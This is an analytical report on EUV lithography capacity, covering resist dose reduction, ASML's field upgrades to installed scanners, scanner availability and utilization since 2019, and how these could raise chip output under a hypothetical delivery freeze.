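**Bake conditions.** Factories normally bake exposed wafers in ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen. In February 2026, imec reported that raising the oxygen to 50% made metal-oxide resists, both a model resist and commercial ones, respond 15–20% faster (Silicon Semiconductor, *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction*, 2026). If the required dose is inversely proportional to response speed, it falls by 13–17%. Related work found reductions of up to 30% in the dose at which the resist begins to harden (SemiWiki), but that is not the dose needed to print a circuit.

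The oxygen result comes from a research tool that imec built to control the air around the wafer, and imec's announcement gives no pitch, roughness or defect density. Equipment makers would need to adapt their baking machines, but not the scanners. More intense baking does not help every resist. In *A High-Resolution EUV Zinc-Oximate Resist*, Chen, Holzmeier and colleagues (2026) found that heat broke bonds throughout a zinc-based resist, which reduced the contrast between exposed and unexposed areas.

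**Underlayers.** A thin film beneath the resist can supply extra electrons and help the resist stick better. Lam Research (2021) reported that a matched underlayer cut the required dose for its dry resist by more than 16%. But the electrons arrive at random too. Chen modelled lines at 56-nanometre pitch in *Underlayer Electrons Enhance EUV Stochastic Defectivity* and found that these electrons can significantly increase defects, so part of the dose reduction may have to be reversed.

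An ordinary EUV mask absorbs light where the image should be dark. A phase-shifting mask reflects a little light from those areas, out of step with the rest, so that the two partly cancel at the edges of features and make them sharper. Sharper edges move less when the photon count varies, so the factory can use a lower dose for the same roughness. *Challenges and limits* reports that the best phase shift is about 216 degrees, rather than the 180 degrees usual in DUV, and that the best material depends on the size and type of feature. When that paper appeared in 2024, no chipmaker was using these masks in EUV mass production. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports printing wiring at 28–36-nanometre pitch in a single exposure, using metal-oxide resist and a mask made from a related class of materials.

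**Smoothing after exposure.** Etching can smooth the edges of the resist by wearing down bumps. It also narrows lines and widens spaces, which shifts the range of sizes that print without breaks or bridges, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Many Options For EUV Photoresists, No Clear Winner*.

A more radical method is directed self-assembly. The factory uses a rough EUV pattern to guide block copolymers, long molecules with two unlike halves that arrange themselves into regular stripes. According to a summary in the EUV Litho workshop abstracts, imec and Intel achieved line-width roughness below 2 nanometres with low-quality resists at half the usual dose. Halving a 60 mJ/cm² dose would raise an NXE:3800E's throughput by 45%, from 152 to 220 wafers per hour. But the method adds process steps, and because it suits repeating patterns, it could help only some layers.

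Other recent results show more progress in resolution than in dose. In January 2025, Lam announced that imec had qualified its dry resist for printing 28-nanometre-pitch wiring directly, for logic at 2 nanometres and below (3D InCites). In Lam's 2021 tests at that pitch, line-width roughness was 2.9–3.1 nanometres. In 2026, a Stanford-led team used an electron beam to print lines at 24-nanometre pitch in an aluminium-based resist, with a roughness of 3.3 nanometres. The IRDS target for edge roughness is 0.8 nanometres from 2028, or about 1.1 nanometres in line width if the two edges vary independently. The measured values are all well above that target, at least before etching, so chipmakers have a strong reason to use better resists to make lines smoother rather than to lower the dose.

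### Where the gains go

A resist that needs a lower dose raises wafer output if the factory keeps making the same chips. If the factory moves to a finer node, the projected 32% rise in dose more than cancels a 20% saving from the resist. If a layer's dose rose from 30 to 90 mJ/cm² over four nodes without any such saving, an NXE:3800E's throughput would fall from 220 to 116 wafers per hour. Better resists slow this decline, and the finer features may still mean more computing power per wafer.

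Even at a fixed node, lower yield can cancel the throughput gain from a lower dose. Suppose a wafer has 20 EUV passes, all at 60 mJ/cm², and the factory cuts every dose by 20%. It can then expose 14% more wafers, but it makes fewer good chips if yield falls by more than 12%, which is only 0.7% per pass. For a chip of one square centimetre with randomly scattered defects, an extra 0.0066 defects per square centimetre in each pass would cancel the gain. For comparison, the imec yield model assigns 0.005 to an entire DUV exposure. The threshold is only about 0.0008 for a chip eight times as large, which is close to the biggest a scanner can print in one field.

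Memory makers have the same problem. A Micron engineer wrote in the workshop abstracts that EUV production of DRAM already operates "near stochastic limits". IRDS also expects that, once chipmakers start stacking transistors, defects per EUV layer will have to fall about tenfold per node, compared with 20% or less per node now. Meeting that target would make it harder to lower doses.

A freeze would make scanner time scarcer and give chipmakers more reason to favour throughput. If they could combine the underlayer and oxygen savings on a 60 mJ/cm² layer without extra defects, the dose would fall by nearly 30% and throughput would rise by about 21%. But some factories already use tuned underlayers, many layers need lower doses to begin with, and chipmakers would use some of the saving to protect yield. For factories that stay at the same node, a more reasonable guess is a gain of 5–15% in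 wafers per hour over several years. At factories that move to finer nodes, throughput per scanner would probably fall unless they also get brighter sources.

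## Upgrades to scanners already installed

ASML also sells upgrades that make installed scanners faster. Its published figures for individual models imply gains of about 5% to 22% in rated throughput. If every scanner shipped so far received the upgrades known for its model, total rated throughput would rise by about 12%, but the remaining gain is smaller because owners have already bought some of these upgrades. Unlike resists, the upgrades come only from ASML, so sales could continue under a delivery freeze only if the rules allowed it.

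### Software and parts

ASML offers both software and hardware upgrades. In July 2026, finance chief Roger Dassen said that much of the upgrade business was "software led" and took little machine time, so customers saw the benefit at once (ASML). ASML doesn't explain what the software changes, but it can only raise a scanner's speed to the limit of the existing hardware. Judging by the scanner's cycle, it might do this through better dose control, which would let the light source run closer to full power, or better motion control, which would shorten the steps between fields.

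Hardware upgrades can go further by fitting older scanners with parts from newer models. Maas and colleagues list the parts ASML improved for the NXE:3600D, including flatter wafer clamps, a chiller for the mask stage and a faster swap between the two tables that hold wafers. The NXE:3800E added faster stages, a faster wafer handler and a new system for handling waste tin. ASML has not published which of these parts it fits to older machines.

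### Ratings before and after

The 2023 roadmap from Maas and colleagues includes three productivity packages, at 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour. The 137 package is most likely for the NXE:3400B, which starts at 112, because it would add almost nothing to the NXE:3400C, which starts at 135. The other two are most likely successive upgrades for the NXE:3400C. None of the three would make the NXE:3600D faster, because it already starts at 160.

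| Model | Rating before (wafers per hour) | Rating after | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 112 | 137 | 22% | 2023 roadmap, model inferred |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 145 | 7% | 2023 roadmap, model inferred |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 160 | 19% | 2023 roadmap, model inferred |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 185 | 16% | ASML test, not a published upgrade |
| NXE:3800E | about 195 | 220 | 13% | Field upgrades completed in 2025 |
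| NXE:3800E | 220 | 230 | 5% | Announced in 2026 |

If this matching is right, ASML's upgrades have twice brought an older model up to the speed of its successor. An upgraded NXE:3400B is slightly faster than an original NXE:3400C, and a fully upgraded NXE:3400C is as fast as an NXE:3600D.

The NXE:3600D is the least certain case. Its figure of 185 wafers per hour comes from ASML's 2022 test with a more reflective collector. In the throughput model, that speed requires about 40% more light at the wafer. A better collector alone seems unlikely to provide that much, so the test probably included other changes. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet has since said that ASML has upgrades for every version of its low-NA scanners, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That includes the NXE:3600D, but ASML has not published a throughput rating for the upgraded scanner.

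ASML does not publish downtime for individual packages, but the extra output would make up for even a fairly long stop. A scanner that is idle for a week and then runs 22% faster makes up the lost wafers in about a month. With a 5% gain, recovery would take about five months, so small upgrades make sense mainly when installation is quick.

### How the NXE:3800E reached 230 wafers per hour

ASML designed the NXE:3800E for 220 wafers per hour but shipped the first machines at about 195, probably because their light sources started at 400 watts instead of 500. In 2025, ASML finished upgrading the machines already in customers' factories to 220.

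This upgrade is the clearest evidence that ASML can greatly improve a scanner after delivery. However, ASML had planned it from the start and had already built the faster stages and wafer handler into the machine. Older models do not have that spare capacity.

The next upgrade, to 230 wafers per hour, was smaller. Dassen said in July 2026 that all NXE:3800Es shipped in the second half of the year would have the 230 configuration. ASML has not said how many older NXE:3800Es have received the upgrade. An early NXE:3800E that gets both upgrades runs 18% faster than it did originally.

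How much an upgrade raises throughput in production depends on whether it provides more light or faster movement. Raising source power from 400 to 500 watts increases throughput by 11% at the test dose of 30 mJ/cm², but by 15% at 60 mJ/cm². An upgrade that raises throughput from 220 to 230 wafers per hour at the test dose gives a gain at 60 mJ/cm² of 3% if it comes from faster movement, but about 6% if it comes from more light.

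### Demand for upgrades

ASML reports upgrades and service together as Installed Base Management sales and does not publish the split. These sales were €2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML (2025)) and €8.2 billion for the full year (ASML). In 2026 they rose to €2.5 billion in the first quarter and €2.8 billion in the second. *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand* (van der Ceelen (2026)) reports €3.3 billion for the third. Sales in the first nine months of 2026 therefore exceeded those for all of 2025.

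Service revenue grows as more scanners enter use. The number of EUV scanners rose by roughly a fifth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If all installed-base sales had grown at that rate, they would have reached €2.4 billion. Actual sales were €0.9 billion higher. Upgrades probably account for much of the difference, although price changes may have contributed and the total also covers DUV machines. Fouquet said that the upgrade business had been surprisingly strong, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026).

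Customers are buying upgrades because they want more output from their existing factories as quickly as possible. Fouquet said they were asking ASML to speed up its upgrade programme, and that ASML planned new products for 2027 and 2028. He also said customers wanted as many upgrades and new scanners as possible. New scanners will mostly go to 2-nanometre production and then 1.4-nanometre, while many upgrades will go to earlier nodes such as 3, 4 and 5 nanometres, where ASML attributes much of the current expansion to AI demand.

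### What an upgrade cannot easily change

ASML has not announced a way to turn an NXE:3400C or NXE:3600D into an NXE:3800E. The conversion would be extensive. An EUV scanner has a bottom module with the wafer stages, a middle module with the projection optics, a top module with the mask stage, and a light source. ASML changed all four for the NXE:3800E.

The light source is probably the easiest part to improve. In the throughput model, giving an NXE:3600D as much light as an NXE:3800E raises its output from 160 to about 186 wafers per hour. That is less than half the increase needed to reach the NXE:3800E's 220, and the rest requires faster stages and wafer handling. The new wafer stages came from the High-NA programme, where ASML needed much more powerful stages to offset the optics' effect on throughput, according to van Gerven in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*.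 Fitting them to an older scanner would mean replacing much of its bottom module, and perhaps its supports and cooling.

Upgrading the optics would be harder still. The NXE:3800E's mirrors have smaller optical errors and adjusters that compensate for heating. Dassen said that ASML would stop building the NXE:3600D around the end of 2026 because it was running out of a component specific to that model, evidently the projection optics made by the German company Zeiss. If ASML cannot readily fit another model's optics even in new machines, replacing the optics in installed ones is unlikely to be practical.

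An upgraded scanner that keeps its old optics and stages may match a newer model's speed but not its precision. The limit on misalignment between machines is 0.9 nanometres for the NXE:3800E, 1.1 for the NXE:3600D and higher still for the NXE:3400C. A faster NXE:3400C can therefore add capacity at older nodes or on less demanding layers, but may not be able to print the finest layers of a new node.

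Upgrading an NXE:3800E to the coming NXE:3800F, rated at 260 wafers per hour, looks more feasible. On the July call, an analyst described the two as having very similar base systems, and ASML did not dispute this. ASML said customers would be able to use the two models side by side on the same production line, but it did not say it would offer a conversion.

ASML has not said whether it could fit its 1,000-watt source to installed scanners. Fouquet said in April 2026 that the source secured "the extensibility of Low NA EUV" for many years (ASML), but he was describing the product line, which leaves open whether machines already sold could get the source.

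The NXE:3800E upgrades suggest that ASML can raise source power in the field, at least within the same design. Installing the 1,000-watt source would be a much larger job because it requires a new droplet generator and extra lasers. With this source, the model gives about 229 wafers per hour for an NXE:3600D, compared with 283 for an NXE:3800E. To reach 229 wafers per hour at the same dose, the NXE:3600D's mask stage would have to scan nearly three times as fast as it does now.

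Older stages can handle high-dose layers more easily because the scanner moves more slowly while exposing them. An NXE:3600D with 700 watts would scan a 60 mJ/cm² layer at the same speed as it now scans a 30 mJ/cm² layer with 350 watts. Throughput on the high-dose layer would rise by 46%, from 109 to 160 wafers per hour, without faster stages. The mirrors would still have to withstand twice the heat, and the NXE:3600D lacks the adjusters ASML added to handle it. A partial power upgrade is therefore more plausible for older scanners than the full 1,000 watts.

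### Upgrades measured in new scanners

The capacity an upgrade adds can be expressed as a number of new machines:

**new-scanner equivalents = machines upgraded × wafers per hour gained ÷ rated throughput of a new scanner**

If ASML upgrades 100 NXE:3800Es from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, together they gain 1,000 wafers per hour. A new NXE:3800E is rated at 230, so the gain equals the capacity of 4.3 new ones. The table applies the same calculation to other upgrades, assuming that new and upgraded machines run the same number of hours and fall equally far short of their ratings.

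| Upgrade to 100 machines | Wafers per hour added | Equivalent new NXE:3800Es |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E, 220 to 230 | 1,000 | 4 |
| NXE:3400C, 135 to 160 | 2,500 | 11 |
| NXE:3600D, 160 to 185 | 2,500 | 11 |
| NXE:3800E, 230 to 260 (hypothetical) | 3,000 | 13 |
| NXE:3800E, 220 to 283 with 1,000 watts (hypothetical) | 6,300 | 27 |
| NXE:3600D, 160 to 230 by full conversion (hypothetical) | 7,000 | 30 |

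At the rate planned for 2027, ASML would deliver 11 new scanners in about seven weeks. One hundred of the upgrades it has already demonstrated would replace only a small part of a year's shipments, though the hypothetical upgrades could replace several months' worth.

The comparison also depends on the model of the new scanner. The same 2,500 wafers per hour equal the output of 11 new NXE:3800Es but 16 new NXE:3600Ds. Similarly, Dassen said ASML's planned 30% increase in scanners in 2027 would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, because 2026 shipments still include the slower NXE:3600D.

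A fleet-wide estimate requires a guess at the mix of models. Maas and colleagues count 53 machines shipped by the end of 2019 and 85 by the end of 2020, before the first NXE:3600D shipped. Dassen's capacity figure implies that roughly a quarter of the 2026 shipments are NXE:3600Ds. A plausible split of the roughly 375 scanners shipped by the end of 2026 is therefore 40 NXE:3400Bs, 65 NXE:3400Cs, 165 NXE:3600Ds and 105 NXE:3800Es.

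At ratings of 112, 135, 160 and 220 wafers per hour, these machines could together process about 63,000 wafers per hour. Raising the ratings to 137, 160, 185 and 230 would add 7,800, or 12%, as much as 34 new NXE:3800Es would. More than half of the gain comes from the NXE:3600D, for which the only evidence of the higher rating is the 2022 test.

The gain still available must be smaller. Owners have had years to install the older packages, and the newest NXE:3800Es already run at 230 wafers per hour. Every upgrade sold in 2026 leaves less to gain after a freeze. A reasonable guess is that known upgrades could still add 5–10%. The products planned for 2027 and 2028 would add to that. For example, if one of them raised all 105 NXE:3800Es to 260 wafers per hour, it would add another 5% of the original total.

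Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that faster scanners produce more chips only if the rest of the factory can handle the extra wafers. Factories could still buy etching, deposition, testing and packaging equipment under a freeze, but many currently lack the floor space for it.

### What would count as a delivery

Chipmakers cannot produce most of these upgrades themselves, because ASML controls the scanner's software and coordinates the suppliers of its lasers and optics. A freeze on complete scanners alone would leave ASML free to sell every upgrade described above. A freeze that also barred ASML from supplying upgrades would stop most of this growth, though chipmakers could still improve their own processes.

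A ban on hardware upgrades would still allow software upgrades, which ASML says make up much of the upgrade business. Software can also be delivered without a physical shipment for customs to stop. The existing limit on throughput upgrades in China covers both kinds because it applies to the machine's performance.

Spare parts are another difficulty, because a repair is also an upgrade if, for example, the replacement collector reflects more light than the old one did when new. A rule could require like-for-like parts, but ASML would then have to keep making old designs, and the rule might ban improvements in reliability as well as speed.

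Major rebuilds would be the hardest upgrades to distinguish from new scanners. ASML already ships new scanners in pieces. If it sent the owner of an NXE:3600D a new source, new stages and new optics in separate shipments, the owner would end up with something close to an NXE:3800E, even though no complete scanner had crossed a border. ASML could also take back an old scanner, rebuild it and return it. A freeze would need to specify how much of a scanner ASML may replace before the scanner counts as new.

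ASML has little reason to offer such rebuilds today because it can use the same parts in new scanners that customers are waiting to buy. A freeze would give it a reason, since it would have factories and suppliers prepared for about 85 scanners a year and no complete machines to sell. If it could convert 85 NXE:3600Ds a year to 230 wafers per hour, it would add as much capacity as 26 new NXE:3800Es, or about 30% of the deliveries the freeze had stopped. It is unknown whether the optics and frames would permit this, but the lack of such a product today is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

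## Uptime, utilization and the wafers actually exposed since 2019

Upgrades raise a scanner's rated throughput, but scanners in production process far fewer wafers than their ratings allow. In 2022, the EUV scanners ASML had shipped averaged about 340,000 wafer passes each, little more than a quarter of what they could have completed running nonstop at their rated speed. If chipmakers could close much of this gap, they could raise output substantially during a delivery freeze without buying anything from ASML.

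### Where a scanner's hours go

SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, publishes a standard called E10 that divides a machine's time into six states.

| State | What happens to the scanner | Available? |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | It exposes production wafers, including repeats of failed exposures | Yes |
| Standby | It works but waits for wafers, a mask or an operator | Yes |
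| Engineering | Engineers use it for experiments or to prepare a new process | Yes |
| Scheduled downtime | Technicians do planned maintenance | No |
| Unscheduled downtime | Technicians repair a fault | No |
| Non-scheduled time | The owner installs it, rebuilds it or shuts the factory | Left out |

Availability is the share of hours in the first three states, leaving out non-scheduled time. Utilization is the share of the available hours that the scanner spends exposing production wafers. (SEMI's own utilization measures divide by total or scheduled hours instead, so published percentages are not always comparable.)

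A scanner can also be productive but slow, for example because of a high dose, a pellicle or a dirty collector. This is speed loss. If non-scheduled time is small, the three quantities combine as follows:

**passes per year = 8,760 hours × availability × utilization × rated throughput × fraction of rated speed**

Suppose an NXE:3800E rated at 220 wafers per hour is available 93% of the time, exposes production wafers for 80% of that time and runs at 60% of its rated speed. It would complete about 860,000 passes a year, or 45% of the 1.93 million its rating implies. Availability, the figure ASML publishes most often, accounts for the smallest loss in this example.

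### Availability is already close to its limit

At the end of 2018, low-NA scanners were available 64% of the time on average worldwide, according to the investor-day slides in ASML's *Form 6-K* (2024). The year-end average rose to 82% in 2019, 84% in 2020, 87% in 2021, 90% in 2022 and 93% in 2023. It reached 93.5% in the third quarter of 2024, and ASML was aiming for 95%.

Newer models helped raise uptime. SemiWiki reports that in early 2022 the NXE:3600D was available about 93% of the time, while the average for all EUV scanners was just under 90%. DUV scanners, a much older technology, were available about 95% of the time, which suggests that 95% is a realistic ceiling for EUV as well.

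Early EUV scanners lost many hours to repairs and modifications. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) gives an average availability of about 75% over 13 weeks, or about 85% for customers who did not take frequent updates. ASML's figure for the end of that year, 82%, lies between the two, perhaps because the averages treat updates differently. Replacing a defective mirror took 48 hours on older machines but only 8 to 10 on the NXE:3400C, because of its modular design. If a scanner needed four such replacements a year, the new design would save about 156 hours, or 1.8% of the year.

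Raising availability from 90% to 95% increases output by 5.6% if nothing else changes. Raising it from 2024's 93.5% to 95% adds only 1.6%, and even 100% availability would add just 7%. If a scanner already sits idle for part of the day because no wafers are ready, an extra available hour may only add to its idle time.

High-NA scanners have more room to improve. Their availability was about 80% early in 2026, according to the news site Circlo, which summarized a Reuters interview with ASML's technology chief. Bits&Chips reports that it had reached 84% by July and that ASML was targeting 90% for the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. The company is trying to reduce planned downtime and unusually long interruptions, partly by applying maintenance methods it developed for low-NA machines. Going from 84% to 93% would raise output by 11%.

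### The record from 2019 to 2023

ASML has published running totals of the wafers exposed on its EUV scanners. The table uses the original chart from Maas and colleagues. The scanner counts include only the NXE:3400B and later models. The last column is the year's exposures divided by the average of the scanner counts at the start and end of the year.

| Period | Total wafers exposed by the end (millions) | Exposed in the period (millions) | Scanners shipped by the end | Passes per scanner |
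|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2018 | 4 | – | 27 | – |
| 2019 | 10 | 6 | 53 | 150,000 |
| 2020 | 26 | 16 | 85 | 230,000 |
| 2021 | 59 | 33 | 127 | 310,000 |
| 2022 | 111 | 52 | 181 | 340,000 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 124 | 13 | 190 | 70,000 |

The totals must count passes, not separate wafers. Tom's Hardware's *AMSL* notes that TSMC made roughly 12 million wafers a year at the time of its 2019 conference report, including those made without EUV. TSMC owned about half of the world's EUV scanners in 2020 and 56% in 2023, according to Liang and Ke. The industry therefore cannot have made 52 million separate wafers with EUV in 2022, but it could have exposed a few million wafers many times each.

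Other figures from ASML mostly agree with the chart. ASML's *2021 Annual Report* gives 26 million wafers by the end of 2020 and more than 59 million a year later. SemiWiki's figure of about 70 million for the first quarter of 2022 also fits. Tom's Hardware gives 4.5 million wafers through 2018, including 2.5 million in 2018. Cutress assigns the 2.5 million to 2019, but the total at the end of that year would then be less than half of ASML's 10 million. He probably misread the dates on the same data by a year.

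ASML said that customers exposed 9 million wafers in the fourth quarter of 2020 (*ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system*, 2021), which is hard to reconcile with its annual figures. It would leave 7 million for the first three quarters combined, and it would mean that quarterly output fell in 2021, to an average of 8.3 million, despite many more machines. Steady growth would put the quarter at about 5 million. Perhaps the 9 million includes earlier wafers that some customers reported late. The annual figures are safer to use than this one or the quarterly estimates in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023), which come from fitting a smooth curve to ASML's totals and so cannot show real jumps or dips.

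Output per scanner more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Availability, taken as the average of each year's opening and closing figures, rose from 73% to about 89%, which alone would raise output by only 21%. Average rated throughput, based on the mix of models estimated earlier, rose by about 20%. Together these would raise output per scanner by about 45%, but it actually rose by about 125%. Most of the remainder probably came from putting more production wafers through machines that owners had previously been installing, testing or using for development. TSMC reported that it doubled the wafers each scanner processed per day between 2019 and 2023, which is consistent with these figures.

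In early 2023, by contrast, output per scanner fell by about 17%, though the totals are rounded and the true drop could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%. The average number of scanners shipped was 20% higher than in 2022, but they exposed 13 million wafers, the same as in an average quarter of 2022. Weak demand is the most likely reason, since ASML's availability figures were still improving and its investor slides describe 2023 as a market downturn, but newly shipped machines may also have contributed.

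ASML appears not to have published a total for all EUV scanners after that point. Its later disclosures cover High-NA machines and describe low-NA use only in general terms. ASML's *2024 Financial performance* attributes part of that year's growth in service sales to higher utilization at certain customers. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* gives the same reason for 2025, along with more scanners in use and more field upgrades. Both statements suggest that chipmakers are now using some of the scanner time that was idle in 2023, but neither gives a number.

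### Scanners that had shipped but were not yet producing

Dividing wafers exposed by scanners shipped understates the output of a working scanner, because new scanners are counted before they can make products. Installation takes months, and the layers a new scanner prints must then match those from existing scanners.

If a scanner enters production six months after ASML ships it, on average, then about 126 machines were working in 2022 instead of 154, and output per working scanner was about 410,000 passes instead of 340,000. The same correction raises the 2021 figure from 310,000 to about 390,000. Most of the growth between 2020 and 2021 was probably real, but the corrected figures show growth of only about 5% in 2022.

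Research machines have a similar effect. ASML's map of EUV customers includes imec and IBM's research centre in Albany, and chipmakers keep scanners in their own development factories. These machines may run experiments for much of the day but expose few wafers. If ten of the 126 scanners in 2022 produced almost nothing, the other 116 averaged about 450,000 passes each.

Some errors go the other way. ASML's wafer total may include exposures on models older than the NXE:3400B, but its scanner count excludes those models. The total also includes test wafers and repeated exposures, which take up scanner time without adding to chip supply. These errors were probably small by 2022, when the newer models far outnumbered the older ones.

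High-NA scanners show how low output can be in the early years. *The Future Of EUV* reports that they had exposed 500,000 wafers by December 2025. ASML's annual report gives more than 400,000 for customers alone, so the higher figure may include wafers exposed at ASML. By mid-July 2026, the total was 1.35 million. If ten machines did the additional work, each averaged 85,000 passes in about six and a half months, or nearly 160,000 a year, which is close to the low-NA average in 2019. The total includes wafers used for early tool certification, testing and research as well as production of Intel's processors, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026).

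### What the busiest scanners achieved

ASML's data also show how far the best machines exceeded the average. In February 2022, an NXE:3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day for the first time. In June, one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week. The abstract of a conference paper by van Es confirms that a customer reached the 3,000-wafer mark, so it was not a demonstration at ASML's factory.

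Three thousand wafers a day is 125 per hour, or 78% of the machine's rated 160. The weekly record averages 121 per hour, which would give 1.06 million passes if sustained for a year. These rates already include every stop during the day or week. In the throughput model, an NXE:3600D that never paused could expose 125 wafers per hour only if the dose were about 48 mJ/cm² or less. The record machine was evidently printing a layer with a moderate dose, and it had a steady supply of wafers.

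A scanner's output over a year is better evidence of what it can sustain than its record day. Maas and colleagues found no scanners that exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2018 or 2019, one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. Reaching 500,000 takes an average of only 57 wafers per hour around the clock, so even these scanners had room to improve.

The 51 scanners must have exposed at least 25.5 million wafers, or about half of the world total in 2022. The other scanners exposed at most 26.5 million, which is no more than about 350,000 each if about 75 of them were in production. If they had also reached 500,000 each, the world total would have been at least 21% higher. Part of this difference was unavoidable, because the less productive group included older, slower models and machines with more difficult layers. But part of it was probably because some factories had not yet filled their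 scanners with work.

### Why production falls so far below the rating

The table starts with the estimated average rating of the scanners shipped by 2022 and allows for the main losses. It assumes an average dose of 50 mJ/cm², which is uncertain, and a six-month delay before new machines start production.

| Average for 2022 | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|
| Rated throughput at 30 mJ/cm² | 137 |
| After raising the dose to 50 mJ/cm² | 103 |
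| After allowing for 89% availability | 91 |
| After leaving out machines not yet in production | 75 |
| Actual average around the clock | 39 |

These losses explain a little over 60% of the gap. Even with them included, the calculation would predict about twice the actual output. The rest of the gap must come from idle and engineering time, research machines, and speed losses beyond those from a moderately higher dose. The public data do not separate these causes. If the average dose was higher than 50 mJ/cm², speed loss accounts for more of the remaining gap and idle time for less.

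Some fine patterns print well only with light that reaches the mask from certain angles, so the scanner cannot use all of its light. The illuminator, a set of mirrors that directs light onto the mask, controls these angles. In one ASML example, printing 15-nanometre holes for DRAM on a low-NA scanner uses only 23% of the light, and the scanner exposes 22 wafers per hour at a dose of 148 mJ/cm². In another, a logic layer with holes 36 nanometres apart needs a dose of 250 mJ/cm² and runs at 52 wafers per hour.

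ASML chose these cases to advertise High-NA scanners, which printed the same patterns at 155 and 136 wafers per hour, so the cases are not typical of production. They are still a good test of the throughput model, which gives 22 and 51 wafers per hour for an NXE:3800E, almost exactly ASML's figures.

The same slides include less extreme cases, in which a low-NA scanner used ordinary chemically amplified resist to print DRAM holes at pitches of 30–40 nanometres with doses of 63–73 mJ/cm². At the two finest pitches, the scanner could again use only 23% of the light. With that limit and a dose of 72 mJ/cm², the model gives about 42 wafers per hour for an NXE:3800E. A scanner working mainly on such layers could therefore fall below 50 wafers per hour without an unusually high dose. That makes Frederick Chen's 2026 estimate for SK hynix more plausible than dose alone would suggest, though his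 other assumptions remain uncertain.

**Mask changes.** Factories usually move wafers in batches of up to 25, and successive batches may need different masks. At 152 wafers per hour, the model's figure for an NXE:3800E at 60 mJ/cm², a batch takes just under 10 minutes. If the scanner then lost, for illustration, one minute to changing the mask and checking its alignment, output would fall by 9%. At 220 wafers per hour, the same delay would reduce output by 13%, because each batch finishes sooner. Any fixed delay between batches therefore reduces the benefit of a faster scanner. A factory can avoid some mask changes by running several batches with the same mask in succession, if enough wafers are ready for that layer.

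**Waiting for wafers.** A factory cannot deliver wafers to each scanner at perfectly regular intervals. Keeping a scanner busy all the time therefore requires a queue. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random processing times, the average wait is:

**wait = processing time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)**

A batch that takes 15 minutes waits an hour on average if the scanner is busy 80% of the time, but nearly five hours if it is busy 95% of the time. Over 20 EUV passes, total waiting would rise from 20 hours to 95. Since finishing a wafer can take six months, chipmakers short of scanners should be willing to accept three extra days. Actual queues can be much longer, because a scanner may break down for days and one delay in the factory can cause others.

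Alignment between layers can also prevent a factory from sending wafers to whichever scanner is free. For the NXE:3800E, ASML specifies a maximum alignment error of 0.8 nanometres between layers printed on the same wafer table, compared with 0.9 on different machines. If a product needs the tighter figure, its wafers must return to the same table even when another scanner is idle. Scanners can also be idle because other equipment, such as the machines that coat or etch wafers, cannot keep up.

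### Is 75 wafers per hour a reasonable assumption?

Patel's calculation of three and a half scanners per gigawatt assumes 75 wafers per hour and 90% availability, or about 590,000 passes a year. Averaged over all hours, including downtime, that is 67.5 wafers per hour, less than a third of the rated 220. It is still about 75% above the average per scanner shipped in 2022, and above the level that only 51 scanners exceeded that year.

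The comparison must allow for faster machines. After the correction for installation time, scanners in 2022 completed about 36% of the passes they would have made running around the clock at their average rated speed. The mix of models estimated for the end of 2026 has an average rating of about 168 wafers per hour before upgrades. At 36% of that rate, each working scanner would complete about 530,000 passes a year, 10% fewer than Patel assumes. An NXE:3800E rated at 220 wafers per hour would complete about 690,000, 17% more than Patel assumes.

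Patel's figure is therefore reasonable for the average scanner in use but probably too low for a new one. His gigawatt would need 3.8 average machines at 530,000 passes each, or 2.9 NXE:3800Es at 690,000. Higher doses at newer nodes would increase both scanner counts, while the stronger demand since 2023 would reduce them.

If an average of about 310 scanners are in production worldwide in 2026, the same method gives a total of roughly 165 million passes, three times as many as in 2022. This estimate could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, because the last published total is more than three years old.

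### How much chipmakers could recover

If shipments of new EUV scanners stopped, output would still rise by about 10% as customers finished installing the roughly 32 scanners shipped in the previous six months. Counting these scanners again as an improvement in utilization would overstate growth.

Among scanners already in production, better availability could add only 1–2%. Fuller use could add more. A useful guide is the 21% that the less productive scanners could have gained in 2022, but ASML's statements for 2024 and 2025 indicate that chipmakers have already used some of this spare capacity. The rest may not be where it is needed. An idle scanner at one chipmaker does not help another unless customers move their designs or the owner sells the machine, and a memory factory cannot readily start making processors.

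Engineering time is another possible source of output. If chipmakers moved 5% of their scanners' available hours from experiments to production, and production had been using 70%, output would rise by about 7%. But they need experiments to develop new nodes, improve yield and test resists that allow lower doses, so cutting too many would slow later growth.

The weekly record was set by a single NXE:3600D, which achieved 76% of its rating under favourable conditions. The average scanner in production achieved only 36%, so matching the record would double output. No factory could expect this across all its layers, because much of the difference is due to doses and patterns that make the scanner run slowly.

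A gain of 5–15% over two or three years is a more reasonable guess for low-NA scanners already in production. It includes higher availability and less idle time, engineering time and delay between batches, but not lower doses or upgrades. If a freeze began during a downturn, there would be more to recover, perhaps another 10–20%, because chipmakers would start with more idle machines.

High-NA scanners could improve much faster but would add little to the total. If each of the 13 machines running or on their way in September 2026 went from 160,000 passes a year to 500,000, together they would add 4.4 million passes a year, less than 3% of the estimated world total.

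## Fewer EUV exposures per wafer

Chipmakers can also make more wafers with the same scanners by exposing each wafer fewer times. If a factory's scanners can do 1 million exposures a year, cutting the number per wafer from 25 to 20 raises capacity from 40,000 wafers to 50,000, or by 25%. TSMC cut about five exposures per wafer when it revised its 3-nanometre process. But each new node tends to need more exposures than the last, so these savings raise output mainly at factories that stay at the same node.

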